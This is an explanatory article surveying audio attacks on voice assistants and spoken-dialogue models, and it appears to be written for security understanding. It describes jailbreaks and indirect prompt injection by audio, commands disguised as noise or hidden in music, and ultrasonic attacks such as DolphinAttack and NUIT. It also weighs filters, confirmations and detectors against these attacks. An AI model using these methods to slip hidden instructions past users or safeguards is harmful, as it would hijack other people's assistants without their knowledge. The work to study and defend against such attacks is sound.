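# Audio attacks on spoken-dialogue models and how far text-trained safeguards protect them

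## How voice systems turn sound into instructions

A spoken-dialogue model is an AI model that people converse with by voice. As with written chatbots, developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that look for forbidden content. Protections developed on written language are called text-trained safeguards. An audio attack is a sound that someone makes or alters to get a voice system to do something its safeguards or its owner would forbid. The sound may be ordinary speech, or it may be a command that a human listener mistakes for noise or does not hear at all.

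More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, in conversation or by dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Voice models have also begun to take actions for users. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes an assistant that the property company Zillow is developing to search for homes and book a viewing from one spoken sentence. An attacker who plants a sentence in the audio can therefore cause effects outside the conversation. How easily such an attack succeeds depends a good deal on the path from the microphone to the model.

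### One request through a cascade

Suppose someone tells a phone, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday." The microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which the phone might measure 24,000 times a second, a common rate for speech software. At that rate, a three-second request becomes a list of 72,000 numbers, called the waveform. In many systems, a program then cuts the waveform into short slices and calculates how much energy each slice holds at each pitch. The result is usually a log-mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and pitch along the other. The numbers in the grid are called acoustic features.

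In a cascade, the features go to a speech recognizer, which turns speech into text. A text model reads the transcript and writes an answer, perhaps after checking the calendar, and a speech synthesizer reads the answer aloud. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT Voice this way, and according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), most deployed systems still use this design.

In a cascade, the text model receives only the transcript, which doesn't record whether the speaker sounded frightened, was a child, or was a voice on the television. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, call cascades "inherently lossy" for this reason, and add that transcription errors accumulate. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an engineering account from OpenAI, name delay as another drawback, since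 each program waits for the one before it. The transcript does help with safety, because a filter can read the spoken request as text before the text model answers. If the recognizer mishears, the filter and the model still read the same incorrect text.

### Sound without a transcript

An end-to-end speech model takes in sound without a separate transcript. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts: an encoder that processes the sound, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model.

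A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. It does all further computation on these embeddings. Engineers can therefore bring in sound either by computing embeddings directly from it or by first turning it into tokens.

The first route uses continuous features. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, write it out with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni as their example. Call the waveform *w* and the grid of acoustic features φ(*w*). The encoder and projector, taken together as a function *f*, turn the grid into *m* audio embeddings:

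*A* = *f*(φ(*w*))

Each audio embedding contains *d* numbers, the same number as a text embedding. If the user has typed *n* tokens, with embeddings *T*, the language model receives the joined sequence (*T*, *A*), which has *n* + *m* rows, and processes every row in the same way. The audio rows need not match the embedding of any word and can take values in between, so a tone of voice or a background hum can affect them. Developers typically start with a language model that has already learned to handle text. They train the encoder and projector first, keeping the language model fixed, and then train all three together.

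The other route uses discrete audio tokens. A tokenizer compares each slice of sound with a fixed stock of patterns, called the codebook, and keeps only the number of the closest match. Developers add these numbers to the language model's vocabulary alongside words. The information kept depends on the tokenizer, as *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Tokenizers from around 2020 kept what a person said but lost the speaker's identity and intonation. Later ones, designed to compress audio, reproduced the sound faithfully but mixed its content with acoustic detail in a way that language models learned poorly. Mimi, the tokenizer of the open model Moshi, produces eight tokens for each slice. The first carries mainly content, and the other seven carry the remaining acoustic detail. At Mimi's 12.5 slices a second, the dentist request takes about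 300 tokens, compared with fewer than ten if typed.

Luo and colleagues see a safety trade-off. Tokens may discard acoustic cues that a safeguard could have used, while continuous features preserve those cues but leave more room for adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a sound, computed to alter how a model interprets it. This is plausible, because a change too small to move a slice of sound to another codebook entry leaves its token the same, whereas almost any change shifts continuous features slightly. But it doesn't settle which kind of model is safer in practice. A perturbation that does move a slice to another entry replaces its token outright, and real models also differ in size and training.

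### Listening while speaking

Older voice systems take turns with the user. A small program detects when the user has stopped talking by waiting for a silence, about 300 milliseconds in the classic designs that Lu and colleagues describe. Such systems are called half-duplex, the standard term, which *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) also uses. A full-duplex system listens while it speaks, so a user can interrupt or correct it mid-sentence. In November 2025, *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) still described most speech models as turn-based. GPT-Live, which OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users in July 2026, is full-duplex.

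Full-duplex behavior does not depend on whether a system is a cascade or end-to-end. *DuplexCascade* achieves it with a cascade by splitting the conversation into very short turns.

Full-duplex conversation is harder to filter than turn-based conversation because it has no gap between the end of a request and the start of the reply in which a filter can run. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still operate on separate messages, so a server reconstructs them from partial transcripts and timing. The wording of the newest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more sound arrives. Finalizing a message too early fragments the record, but waiting delays every check that depends on the transcript.

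### Where safeguards can sit

In refusal training, developers train a model on examples until it tends to decline harmful requests. This tendency is part of the model itself, so it doesn't need a transcript to work, but only tests can show whether it works as well on sound as on text.

An input filter examines the request before the model answers. It may be a set of rules or a guard model, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. In a cascade, the filter reads the transcript. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this chained design to anyone who wants to inspect each stage, for instance to run policy checks before the text model responds. With an end-to-end model, any transcript comes from a second program running alongside. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that this transcript can arrive after the reply has started, and that developers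 should treat it as a "rough guide" to the user's words rather than a copy of how the model interpreted the audio. A filter could therefore approve one sentence while the model acts on another. Developers can switch off automatic replies and check the input first, but this adds some delay, and the transcript may still differ from the model's interpretation.

An output filter checks the reply instead. Strange audio is less likely to defeat it, because a harmful answer is harmful however the request got in. In the toolkit that *Building Voice Agents* documents, the filter checks the transcript of the reply every 100 characters by default. Generating text usually takes less time than speaking it, so the filter can often cut the reply off before the user hears the unsafe part. But the check runs alongside the reply without delaying it, so some unsafe speech may still get through.

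The last place for a check is between the model's decision and the outside world. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes approvals that pause the system before a sensitive action, such as a cancellation, until a person accepts or rejects it. In the dentist example, the phone would display the new date and wait for a tap. The person reviews the proposed action, whatever sound led to it, but this check doesn't prevent harm caused by the words of an answer.

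### Two attackers

One kind of attacker is the user, who tries to get an answer that the model's safety training should prevent. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The user chooses every word and sound, can often type as well, and can try again after a failure. The user does not need to deceive anyone else, so the audio can sound as strange as necessary.

The other attacker is a third party who wants to misuse someone else's assistant. One method is to hide an instruction in audio that another person gives to the model, such as a recording the victim wants summarized. (Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection.) Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, explain why this attacker is in a weaker position. The third party can tamper with the recording but can't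 see or control what the user asks about it, and the instruction has to escape notice because the user is present and may be listening. A command played from a loudspeaker near another person's phone must also go unnoticed.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks, listing jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack and indirect prompt injection as a separate class. The distinction matters because a safeguard that works against one attacker can be useless against the other. Refusal training targets requests that are harmful whoever makes them, but a third party's instruction may be an ordinary one that the owner might well give, such as emailing a file to a certain address. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that a hijacked model's response can comply with safety policies and still do damage. Asking the user to confirm an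 action helps against injection because the person it would hurt sees it first, but it is no use against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

Attacks of both kinds can be white-box or black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access makes perturbations far easier to compute, because the attacker can calculate how each small change in the sound would change the output. Anyone can get this access to a model whose developer has published the parameters. Commercial services usually keep their parameters private, but some companies also release models closely related to the ones they sell, which an attacker can study. A successful white-box attack on an open model is therefore good evidence of a weakness in that model, but weaker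 evidence about a closed service that nobody has tested.

### Counting successes and refusals

Researchers usually summarize a test by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that produce an unsafe result. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. If it gives unsafe answers to 20 of the harmful ones and refuses 8 of the harmless ones, its attack success rate is 20% and its wrongful refusal rate is 8%. If the developer then adds a strict filter, the attack success rate might fall to 5% while the wrongful refusal rate rises to 30%.

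Whether the filter is an improvement depends on who uses the system and what the system does. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and the filter prevents 15 unsafe answers while turning away about 22,000 more harmless requests. That trade-off could be good for a model that might help with a mass-casualty weapon and terrible for one that books dental appointments. The attack success rate means little on its own, because a system that refuses every request has a rate of zero.

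The success rate also depends on whether it is counted by attempt or by request. Suppose an attacker tries each of the 100 harmful requests ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate by attempt is 5%. If those 50 successes fall on 40 different requests, the rate by request is 40%. As a real example, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a rate of 0.071, or about 7 in 100, across ten open models for harmful requests spoken without disguise and with no added defense.

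A low attack success rate can also come from a model that handles speech badly. Of the 80 harmful requests that failed in the invented test, the model may have refused 30 and misheard the other 50, answering a different question or producing nonsense. The attack success rate would be 20% even if the model had refused all 80, but here refusal training accounts for only 30 of the failures. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found a similar pattern in failed spoken attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni. It classed only 13.1% as real refusals, and in most of the rest the model broke off early or repeated itself.

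Such protection is accidental, and the next improvement in the model's handling of speech may remove it. It also distorts comparisons between text and speech, because a model that understands text better than speech can look safer when spoken to. Researchers can guard against this error by asking the same model harmless spoken questions with known answers, and by counting refusals separately from nonsensical replies.

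## Commands disguised as noise or concealed in other sounds, 2016 to 2019

Early voice assistants obeyed any voice within range, including voices on television. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast an advert in which an employee asked, "Okay Google, what is a Whopper burger?" The first two words wake Google's assistant. According to the BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia*, Google Home speakers and some Android phones responded by reading out Wikipedia's description of the burger. Members of the public edited that description, and one of them added cyanide to the ingredients. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King’s Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, reported that Google intervened to stop the advert from activating its speakers. The president of a privacy group told Roberts that the group had already warned US regulators that "it is not simply the owner that activates the device."

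A similar story from three months earlier is harder to confirm. A presenter in San Diego repeated a child's words on air: "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse." The BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment* reported that the remark woke Amazon Echo speakers across the city, and that some reportedly tried to order dollhouses. The fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received one and found none. Amazon told Snopes that a purchase also needed a spoken "yes". That makes accidental orders unlikely, but an attacker could include the "yes" in the recording.

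These commands were audible, so an owner who heard one could cancel it. Security researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a command from the owner and still have the device obey it.

### Speech that sounds like noise

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, tested two ways of disguising speech as noise. The black-box method targeted Google's recognizer on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6. A recognizer keeps only a summary of the sound, called its acoustic features. The researchers removed much of the detail that this summary leaves out but people use to follow speech, and added noise. They played the resulting commands from a loudspeaker about three meters from the phones, in a conference room with background recordings of a shopping mall, a casino and other noisy places.

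To measure what people understood, Carlini and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write down what they heard. No worker heard both the normal and the disguised version of a command. Four of the researchers, who did not know which version each worker had heard, judged whether each answer had the same meaning as the command. The task was easier than understanding a disguised command in everyday life, because the workers knew that the recordings contained speech, could replay them and earned a bonus for each correct answer. A distracted person who heard the recording only once would presumably do worse.

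The table gives the share of trials in which the phones recognized each command and the share of answers in which listeners understood it.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, disguised | Listeners, normal | Listeners, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

"OK Google" only wakes the phone, and manufacturers tune their devices to detect it, so it probably survives more distortion than other words. The result for "Turn on airplane mode" is a better guide to how well the attack works with commands that carry out an action. The phones recognized the disguised version in fewer than half of the trials, and about a quarter of the listeners' answers were right.

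The disguise failed for "Call 911", which listeners understood more often than the phones recognized it. Before testing the recording, the researchers had thought it was unintelligible. They already knew the words, and people find it very hard not to hear words they expect.

The white-box version targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer. The researchers computed new audio instead of degrading a recording. They designed it so that Sphinx would match it to the right sequence of speech sounds, with each sound much shorter than in human speech. People rely on the length of speech sounds, but Sphinx is fairly insensitive to it. The researchers judged that only one of 377 answers from listeners had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. In a second test, they placed a disguised command between two phrases spoken by a person, and only 24% of listeners tried to write down the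 command.

Sphinx recognized one of these commands in 82 of 100 playings. But the loudspeaker stood half a meter from the microphone in a room with almost no background noise, and computing a single command for a single loudspeaker took 32 hours. In 2016, the researchers had one method for making commands that people could hardly ever understand and another for making commands that worked on popular phones across a room, but no method that achieved both.

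Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, tried to close this gap by targeting the step that calculates the features, which works much the same way in many systems. This step gives nearly the same result for many different waveforms. For example, it typically records how strong each tone is within a short slice of sound but drops the tone's phase, or where in its cycle the tone starts. Scrambling the phases can make the sound a harsh, broken noise to a person while barely changing the features.

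The disguised recordings took seconds to produce instead of 32 hours. Supplied as files, they worked on all 12 systems the team tried. Ten were recognizers, including commercial ones from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and two were Microsoft services that identify speakers. The team then played four phrases, such as "open the door", from a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone. Five commercial recognizers transcribed 16 of the 20 recordings correctly.

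Abdullah and colleagues did not test any listeners. They argue that established research on hearing already shows why people would not understand such sounds, and that a small study would add only anecdotes. They also criticize the earlier study's Mechanical Turk tests for failing to control for age, first language, hearing and equipment. These criticisms are fair, but the "Call 911" case is a good reason to test anyway, because it shows that experts can be badly wrong about what strangers will understand.

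Their other argument has held up better. They point out that training a more robust model may not help, because a disguised command produces nearly the same features as a normal one. The log-mel spectrograms that many current speech models use also record energy and discard phase, so in principle they have the same ambiguity. Tests on systems from 2019 can't show whether a current model would accept these particular recordings.

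### Notify, challenge or classify

Carlini and colleagues also examined three kinds of remedy. The simplest is to notify the user with a beep, a vibration or a light whenever the device accepts a command. A beep would be hard to hide. The researchers modeled an attacker trying to cancel it with an opposing sound and found this nearly impossible, even under assumptions that unrealistically favored the attacker. But notification only works if the user is present, notices the signal and can undo the action. People tend to ignore computer security warnings, and the researchers saw little reason to expect them to pay more attention to these.

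A device can instead ask the user to respond before it acts. Requiring a fixed "yes" adds little protection, because the attacker can disguise that too. The researchers therefore considered audio CAPTCHAs, puzzles made of distorted speech that people should be able to solve and computers should not. They ran 50 puzzles from each of two services through Google's recognizer. It perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of Google's puzzles and more than half of the other service's.

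An audio CAPTCHA protects against hidden commands only while people hear better than machines. Better recognizers therefore weaken this defense, but they don't necessarily stop the attack, which requires only that people and machines hear differently. Asking the user to confirm a command on the screen avoids this problem but gives up some of the convenience of a voice interface.

The last remedy is to classify the sound before acting on it. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on normal speech and on commands disguised by the black-box method. It caught 99.8% of the disguised commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the normal ones. It caught only 69.3% of 51 commands made with the white-box method, which was not represented in its training data. On 569 recordings of people speaking English with different accents, it wrongly rejected 0.8%.

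The drop from 99.8% to 69.3% is the most informative of these results. A classifier is trained on known attacks, and a new attack may sound different. The tests also did not include an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the classifier and designs commands to get past it. The researchers acknowledge that such an attacker might succeed.

A cruder defense was to discard a random part of every recording before recognition. A disguised command is already close to the limit of what a recognizer can transcribe, so a small loss should hurt it more than it hurts normal speech. Discarding 8% of each recording cut the share of disguised commands that Google's recognizer transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by about 1%. Discarding 20% cut the share to 7.5%, but accuracy on normal speech fell by about 14%, which few users would tolerate.

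Another possible defense is to recognize the owner's voice, which Google and Apple already offered in 2016. But the two Microsoft services that Abdullah and colleagues tested in 2019 still attributed the disguised recordings to the original speakers. An attacker with a suitable recording of the owner could therefore pass such a check, unless the device also tested whether the sound came from a live person.

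### Ordinary sounds with a different transcript

A burst of strange noise may still make an owner suspicious. An adversarial perturbation avoids this by hiding the command in a sound that the owner has no reason to question, such as a song or someone else's speech. Write *C* for the recognizer, *x* for the original recording and *t* for the transcript that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an added sound δ, as quiet as possible, such that

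*C*(*x* + δ) = *t*

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings of speech so that Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural-network speech recognizer, would transcribe them as phrases they had chosen. They had white-box access to the recognizer. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech produced the chosen transcript exactly in all 1,000 cases.

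On average, the added sound's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's, or about one thirty-fifth as high. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. But in the loudest cases, the added sound's peak was about a sixth as high as the recording's, which many people would probably notice. The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences, though the music needed a louder change than speech did.

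Carlini and Wagner invited readers to listen to their examples but ran no formal listening test. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues considered the earlier perturbations easy for people to notice. They made theirs harder to hear through auditory masking, in which a loud sound covers a quieter one close to it in pitch. In a study with listeners, the changes were effectively imperceptible, yet the recognizer still produced the chosen sentence every time.

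### Why a small change is enough

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 slices per second and calculates the probability of each letter in each slice. It then searches for the most probable phrase. To change the transcript, an attacker only has to make another phrase slightly more probable than the correct one.

A simplified calculation shows how a quiet sound can change what a speech recognizer transcribes. Suppose the recognizer's score for the attacker's phrase were a weighted sum of the *n* numbers in the waveform, with every weight either +1 or −1. If the attacker raises each number with weight +1 by a small amount ε and lowers each number with weight −1 by the same amount, the score rises by *n*ε. Random noise of the same size pushes about as many numbers the wrong way as the right way, so its effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about √*n* × ε. One second of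 sound at DeepSpeech's rate contains 16,000 numbers, so the attacker's change moves the score about √16,000, or 126, times as far as random noise of the same loudness, even though a person would hear both as a faint hiss.

Real speech recognizers are more complicated than a weighted sum. Carlini and Wagner found that a single calculated adjustment to the audio could make a transcript wrong, but producing a chosen phrase took many small adjustments. Still, an attacker without white-box access doesn't know whether to raise or lower each number in the recording.

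*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an attack that does not require knowing the model's internal workings. It added faint noise to recordings and produced the chosen result in 87% of attempts, while 89% of listeners' judgments of the recordings stayed the same. However, *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, lists this attack as working on single words, not sentences. According to the survey, attacks that use repeated queries to estimate how to alter a recording need hundreds of thousands of queries for each one. Commercial services usually charge for each query, so such an attack would be expensive, and the number of queries would make it conspicuous.

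### From a file to a room

Carlini and Wagner's attack worked when they supplied their recordings to DeepSpeech as files, but failed when they played them through a loudspeaker. A perturbation depends on thousands of small changes acting together, and the loudspeaker, the echoes in the room and the microphone all alter them. Random noise too weak to affect the transcript of normal speech also defeated the attack. They could make a perturbation survive such noise, but it had to be about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 decibels louder. Defenders can use this fragility to detect attacks by altering a recording slightly and comparing the two transcripts.

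Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs and got them to work through the air. Their main target was Kaldi, an open-source speech recognizer to which they had white-box access. They produced more than 200 altered songs, and Kaldi transcribed every word of the hidden commands when given the songs as files. For the test through the air, they remade two of the commands to allow for noise and played them 1.5 meters from an iPhone, which recorded them. They knew of no commercial device that used Kaldi, so they passed the recordings to Kaldi themselves.

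The results depended heavily on the loudspeaker. One hidden command, a request to call a string of digits, had a success rate of 96% with a portable JBL speaker and 60% with a laptop. Yuan and colleagues define success as the share of words that the recognizer gets right, so these figures overstate how often the whole command got through, and one wrong digit is enough to make the call fail.

The versions for playing aloud were also much less subtle. The added sound had around 70% of the song's power in the versions that worked through the air, compared with at most about 4% in the file versions. When the researchers asked 204 people on Mechanical Turk to listen to the songs, between 15% and 28% noticed something abnormal in the file versions, depending on the type of music, and an average of 65% did in the versions for playing aloud.

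Yet none of the listeners identified a single word of a hidden command, even after playing a song several times. On average, 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or something like a radio, and only about 2% thought it was part of the song. These commands were hidden in a weaker sense than those of Qin and colleagues, because people could hear that something was wrong. But they had an innocent explanation for it, since cheap speakers often distort music.

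Qin and colleagues also worked on making their perturbations survive a room, but they tested them only in simulated rooms. The survey by Abdullah and colleagues concludes that attacks hidden in clean-sounding audio had seen limited success through the air. The few that worked needed white-box knowledge and access to the victim's equipment, had a short range and were sensitive to background noise. (Ultrasonic commands, which people can't hear at all, exploit the microphone instead.)

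### From one recognizer to another

An attacker without access to a commercial recognizer might compute a perturbation on an open one and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. It mostly failed with speech, though it is common with images, where a picture altered to fool one program often fools another.

Abdullah and colleagues tested whether recordings designed to attack one model also work on another, under conditions that should have helped the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data and design, varying only the random numbers from which training started. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to produce 17,243 recordings that one copy transcribed as chosen phrases, such as "open the door". No other copy transcribed any of them as the chosen phrase. The recordings also failed to transfer between further copies trained from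 identical starting numbers, which the researchers attribute to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training calculations. A second method, tested with more than 200,000 recordings, also failed every time.

Perturbations did sometimes transfer to another model when the target was the transcript that the recognizer already ranked second most likely, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". With these targets, 6.5% of the quieter perturbations transferred and 40% of the louder ones. A louder perturbation can push the recording well past the point at which the transcript switches, so it is more likely to work on a model that switches at a different point. But such small changes to the transcript are of little use to an attacker.

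Despite these results, recognizers do have some weaknesses in common. Yuan and colleagues produced songs that both Kaldi and DeepSpeech transcribed as the hidden command, though this required white-box access to both. The noise-like commands of 2019 worked on many systems because they exploited features those systems share rather than the parameters of any one model. The survey also lists Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack that reached commercial recognizers over the air without white-box access.

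Some songs made for Kaldi in the CommanderSong tests also worked on the recognizer of the Chinese company iFLYTEK, whose internals the researchers could not see. Two iFLYTEK products transcribed "open the door" and "good night" every time. "Airplane mode on" had a 66% success rate on one product and failed completely on the other. The researchers also put "open the door" in a YouTube video and a radio broadcast, and iFLYTEK's phone software displayed the words. None of the songs worked on DeepSpeech without further changes.

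Abdullah and colleagues suggest that iFLYTEK may have built its recognizer by further training Kaldi's published model. A perturbation might then carry over from one to the other because the extra training changes the model only slightly. This is a guess about one company, but if it is right, an attacker who studies an open model related to a commercial one may be more likely to succeed than the DeepSpeech experiments suggest, because those experiments compared models trained separately from scratch.

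## Commands sent as ultrasound

Perturbations computed for one recognizer usually fail on another, and a command disguised as noise is still loud enough to notice. Ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear, avoids both problems. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used it to send spoken commands to phones, smart speakers and a car. The attack exploits a weakness in the microphone, so it worked on recognizers from several companies.

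### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal in exact proportion to the sound that reaches it. Real microphones and their amplifiers come close to this for ordinary sounds, but loud ultrasound brings out a small error. Zhang and colleagues describe the output *r* for an incoming sound *s* as

*r* = *as* + *bs*²

Because *b* is small, the squared term hardly matters when the sound is quiet. But doubling *s* doubles *as* and quadruples *bs*², so the error grows quickly with loudness.

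Squaring also creates new pitches. Suppose the sound consists of two pure tones, cos *pt* and cos *qt*, where *t* is time and *p* and *q* set the pitches. Then

*s*² = 1 + ½ cos 2*pt* + ½ cos 2*qt* + cos (*p* + *q*)*t* + cos (*p* − *q*)*t*

Both original tones may be too high to hear, but the last term is a tone whose frequency is the difference between theirs, which can fall within the range of speech. The device filters out frequencies above human hearing only after this tone has formed, so the filter removes the original tones and the other new ones but leaves the difference tone.

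Speech is a mixture of many tones, so an attacker can choose ultrasonic frequencies whose differences match the tones of a sentence. The recognizer then receives something close to an ordinary recording of that sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the word "Hey", using a standard measure of how far a recording's acoustic features differ from the original's. The word scored 3.1 when they played it aloud and 7.6 when they sent it as ultrasound. Recognition usually works at scores below 8, so the ultrasonic version was just within the usable range.

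### Devices, commands and distances

The team tested seven recognition systems on 16 devices. The systems included Apple's Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice, Huawei's HiVoice, Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa. Siri started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, which would let an attacker see and hear the phone's surroundings. Google Now switched a phone to airplane mode, an Amazon Echo played music, and the researchers manipulated an Audi's navigation system.

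Wake phrases such as "Hey Siri" were tested separately from commands, which were sent after the device had been woken by hand. A command counted as a success only if the recognizer got every word right. For each of nine devices, the table gives the greatest distance at which wake phrases worked and the greatest distance at which commands worked.

| Device | Assistant | Command | Wake phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
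| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Lenovo ThinkPad | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Huawei Honor 7 | HiVoice | 13 cm | 14 cm |
| LG Nexus 5X | Google Now | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 cm |

Siri appears at both the top and the bottom of the table, which is good evidence that the microphone hardware matters more than the recognizer. The distances somewhat overstate the attack's practical range because they come from laboratory equipment, and a portable version reached 27 centimeters at most. Background noise also weakened the attack. An Apple Watch obeyed "Turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, in 80% of trials with café noise and in 30% with street noise.

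The researchers set up Siri on an iPhone 4s with one synthetic voice as its owner's. Siri was supposed to wake only for that voice, but 35 of the 89 others they tried also woke it. Once awake, it accepted commands in any voice.

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported attacks from longer distances. An Android phone three meters away turned on airplane mode in 50 of 50 attempts, and an Amazon Echo two meters away added milk to a shopping list in 40 of 50. Song and Mittal attributed the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone. They reported no listening test, and Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that the sound had become partly audible at that range.

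Loudspeakers, like microphones, are slightly non-linear, so when an attacker turns up the ultrasound to reach farther, the loudspeaker starts to emit the command as audible speech. Roy and colleagues found a way to keep this leakage inaudible while extending the attack's range to about 7.6 meters. The attack worked from outside a house through open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

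Newer devices still have the weakness. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) reports tests on 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. The iPhone accepted a command to send a message in 90% of attempts from 9.2 meters. Against the other devices, the attack had an average range of 8.85 meters and success rates above 76%. Of 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30, only a few heard anything, and only within half a meter of the source.

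### Who has to be nearby

All of these experiments needed a loudspeaker fairly close to the device, because air absorbs ultrasound much faster than it absorbs speech. (Microphones also respond to light, and *MetaGuardian* (2025) describes laser attacks that work from more than 100 meters.) But the attacker doesn't have to own the loudspeaker or be in the room.

Xia, Chen and Xu, in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, hid commands in audio that the victim's own equipment would play, such as the sound on a web page. They used near-ultrasound, at the upper edge of human hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce. In one test, a page open on an iMac made a nearby Android phone open a smart lock. The attack worked on 16 of 17 devices when a separate device played the sound, and on ten when the same device played it and picked it up. In the same-device test, three iPhone models carried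 out commands without an audible reply. A phone's loudspeaker reached less than 10 centimeters, though larger loudspeakers reached farther.

Uploading a file directly to a model bypasses the microphone, so nothing turns the ultrasound into speech. Many speech models could not represent ultrasound anyway. A digital recording needs at least two samples per vibration, so audio sampled 24,000 times a second can only capture frequencies up to 12,000 Hz, well below ultrasound.

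A file can still be dangerous if someone plays it aloud near a voice assistant. Compression sometimes prevents this. Xia and colleagues found that saving the audio as an MP3, which discards very high pitches, stopped the attack on Siri devices but not on those running Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana. Ultrasound could also affect a recording while a phone is making it, for example at a meeting. The command would then be recorded as ordinary speech, audible to anyone who played the file back.

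### Changing the microphone

Zhang and colleagues proposed that manufacturers build microphones that suppress ultrasound, or add a circuit that detects ultrasound carrying speech and subtracts the resulting voice before the device digitizes the signal. They did not report building either design, but noted that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well.

Xia and colleagues later found that the iPhone 6 Plus resists these commands because it amplifies sound less than later iPhones do, which keeps its amplifier in the range where the response is linear. The lower amplification also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. When the researchers played a softly spoken, ordinary command from 50 centimeters away, the phone woke in 10% of trials and never recognized the command, while an iPhone X and an iPhone XR woke and recognized it every time. Less amplification is therefore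 a poor remedy, but suppressing ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier should not make speech harder to pick up.

Roy and colleagues consider the problem easy to solve with new hardware, since an extra microphone for ultrasound would reveal the attack. But new hardware would not protect the devices people already own.

### Finding traces in the recording

The remedy for existing devices is software that recognizes ultrasonic commands by the traces they leave in a recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell such commands from normal recordings. They recorded "Hey Siri" in 12 synthetic voices, playing each voice once as audible sound and once as ultrasound. They trained the classifier on ten of the 24 recordings, and it classified the other 14 correctly.

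This shows that the two kinds of recording differ, but it is little evidence of how often the classifier would fail in use. Only seven of the test recordings were attacks, and a classifier that missed one attack in three would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. The test also used only one phrase and included no human voices or adaptive attacker.

Roy and colleagues explained where a more dependable trace might come from. If *v* is the voice in the hidden command, then, apart from a constant and the overall volume, the microphone records

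*v* + ½*v*²

The *v* term is the command, and the ½*v*² term is a by-product that ordinary speech lacks. Part of the by-product falls below the lowest pitch of the human voice, where normal speech has almost no energy, and it rises and falls with the voice. Because a square is never negative, the by-product also makes the waveform lopsided. An attacker can add noise to hide the pattern, but the noise itself adds energy to this low range, which should have almost none.

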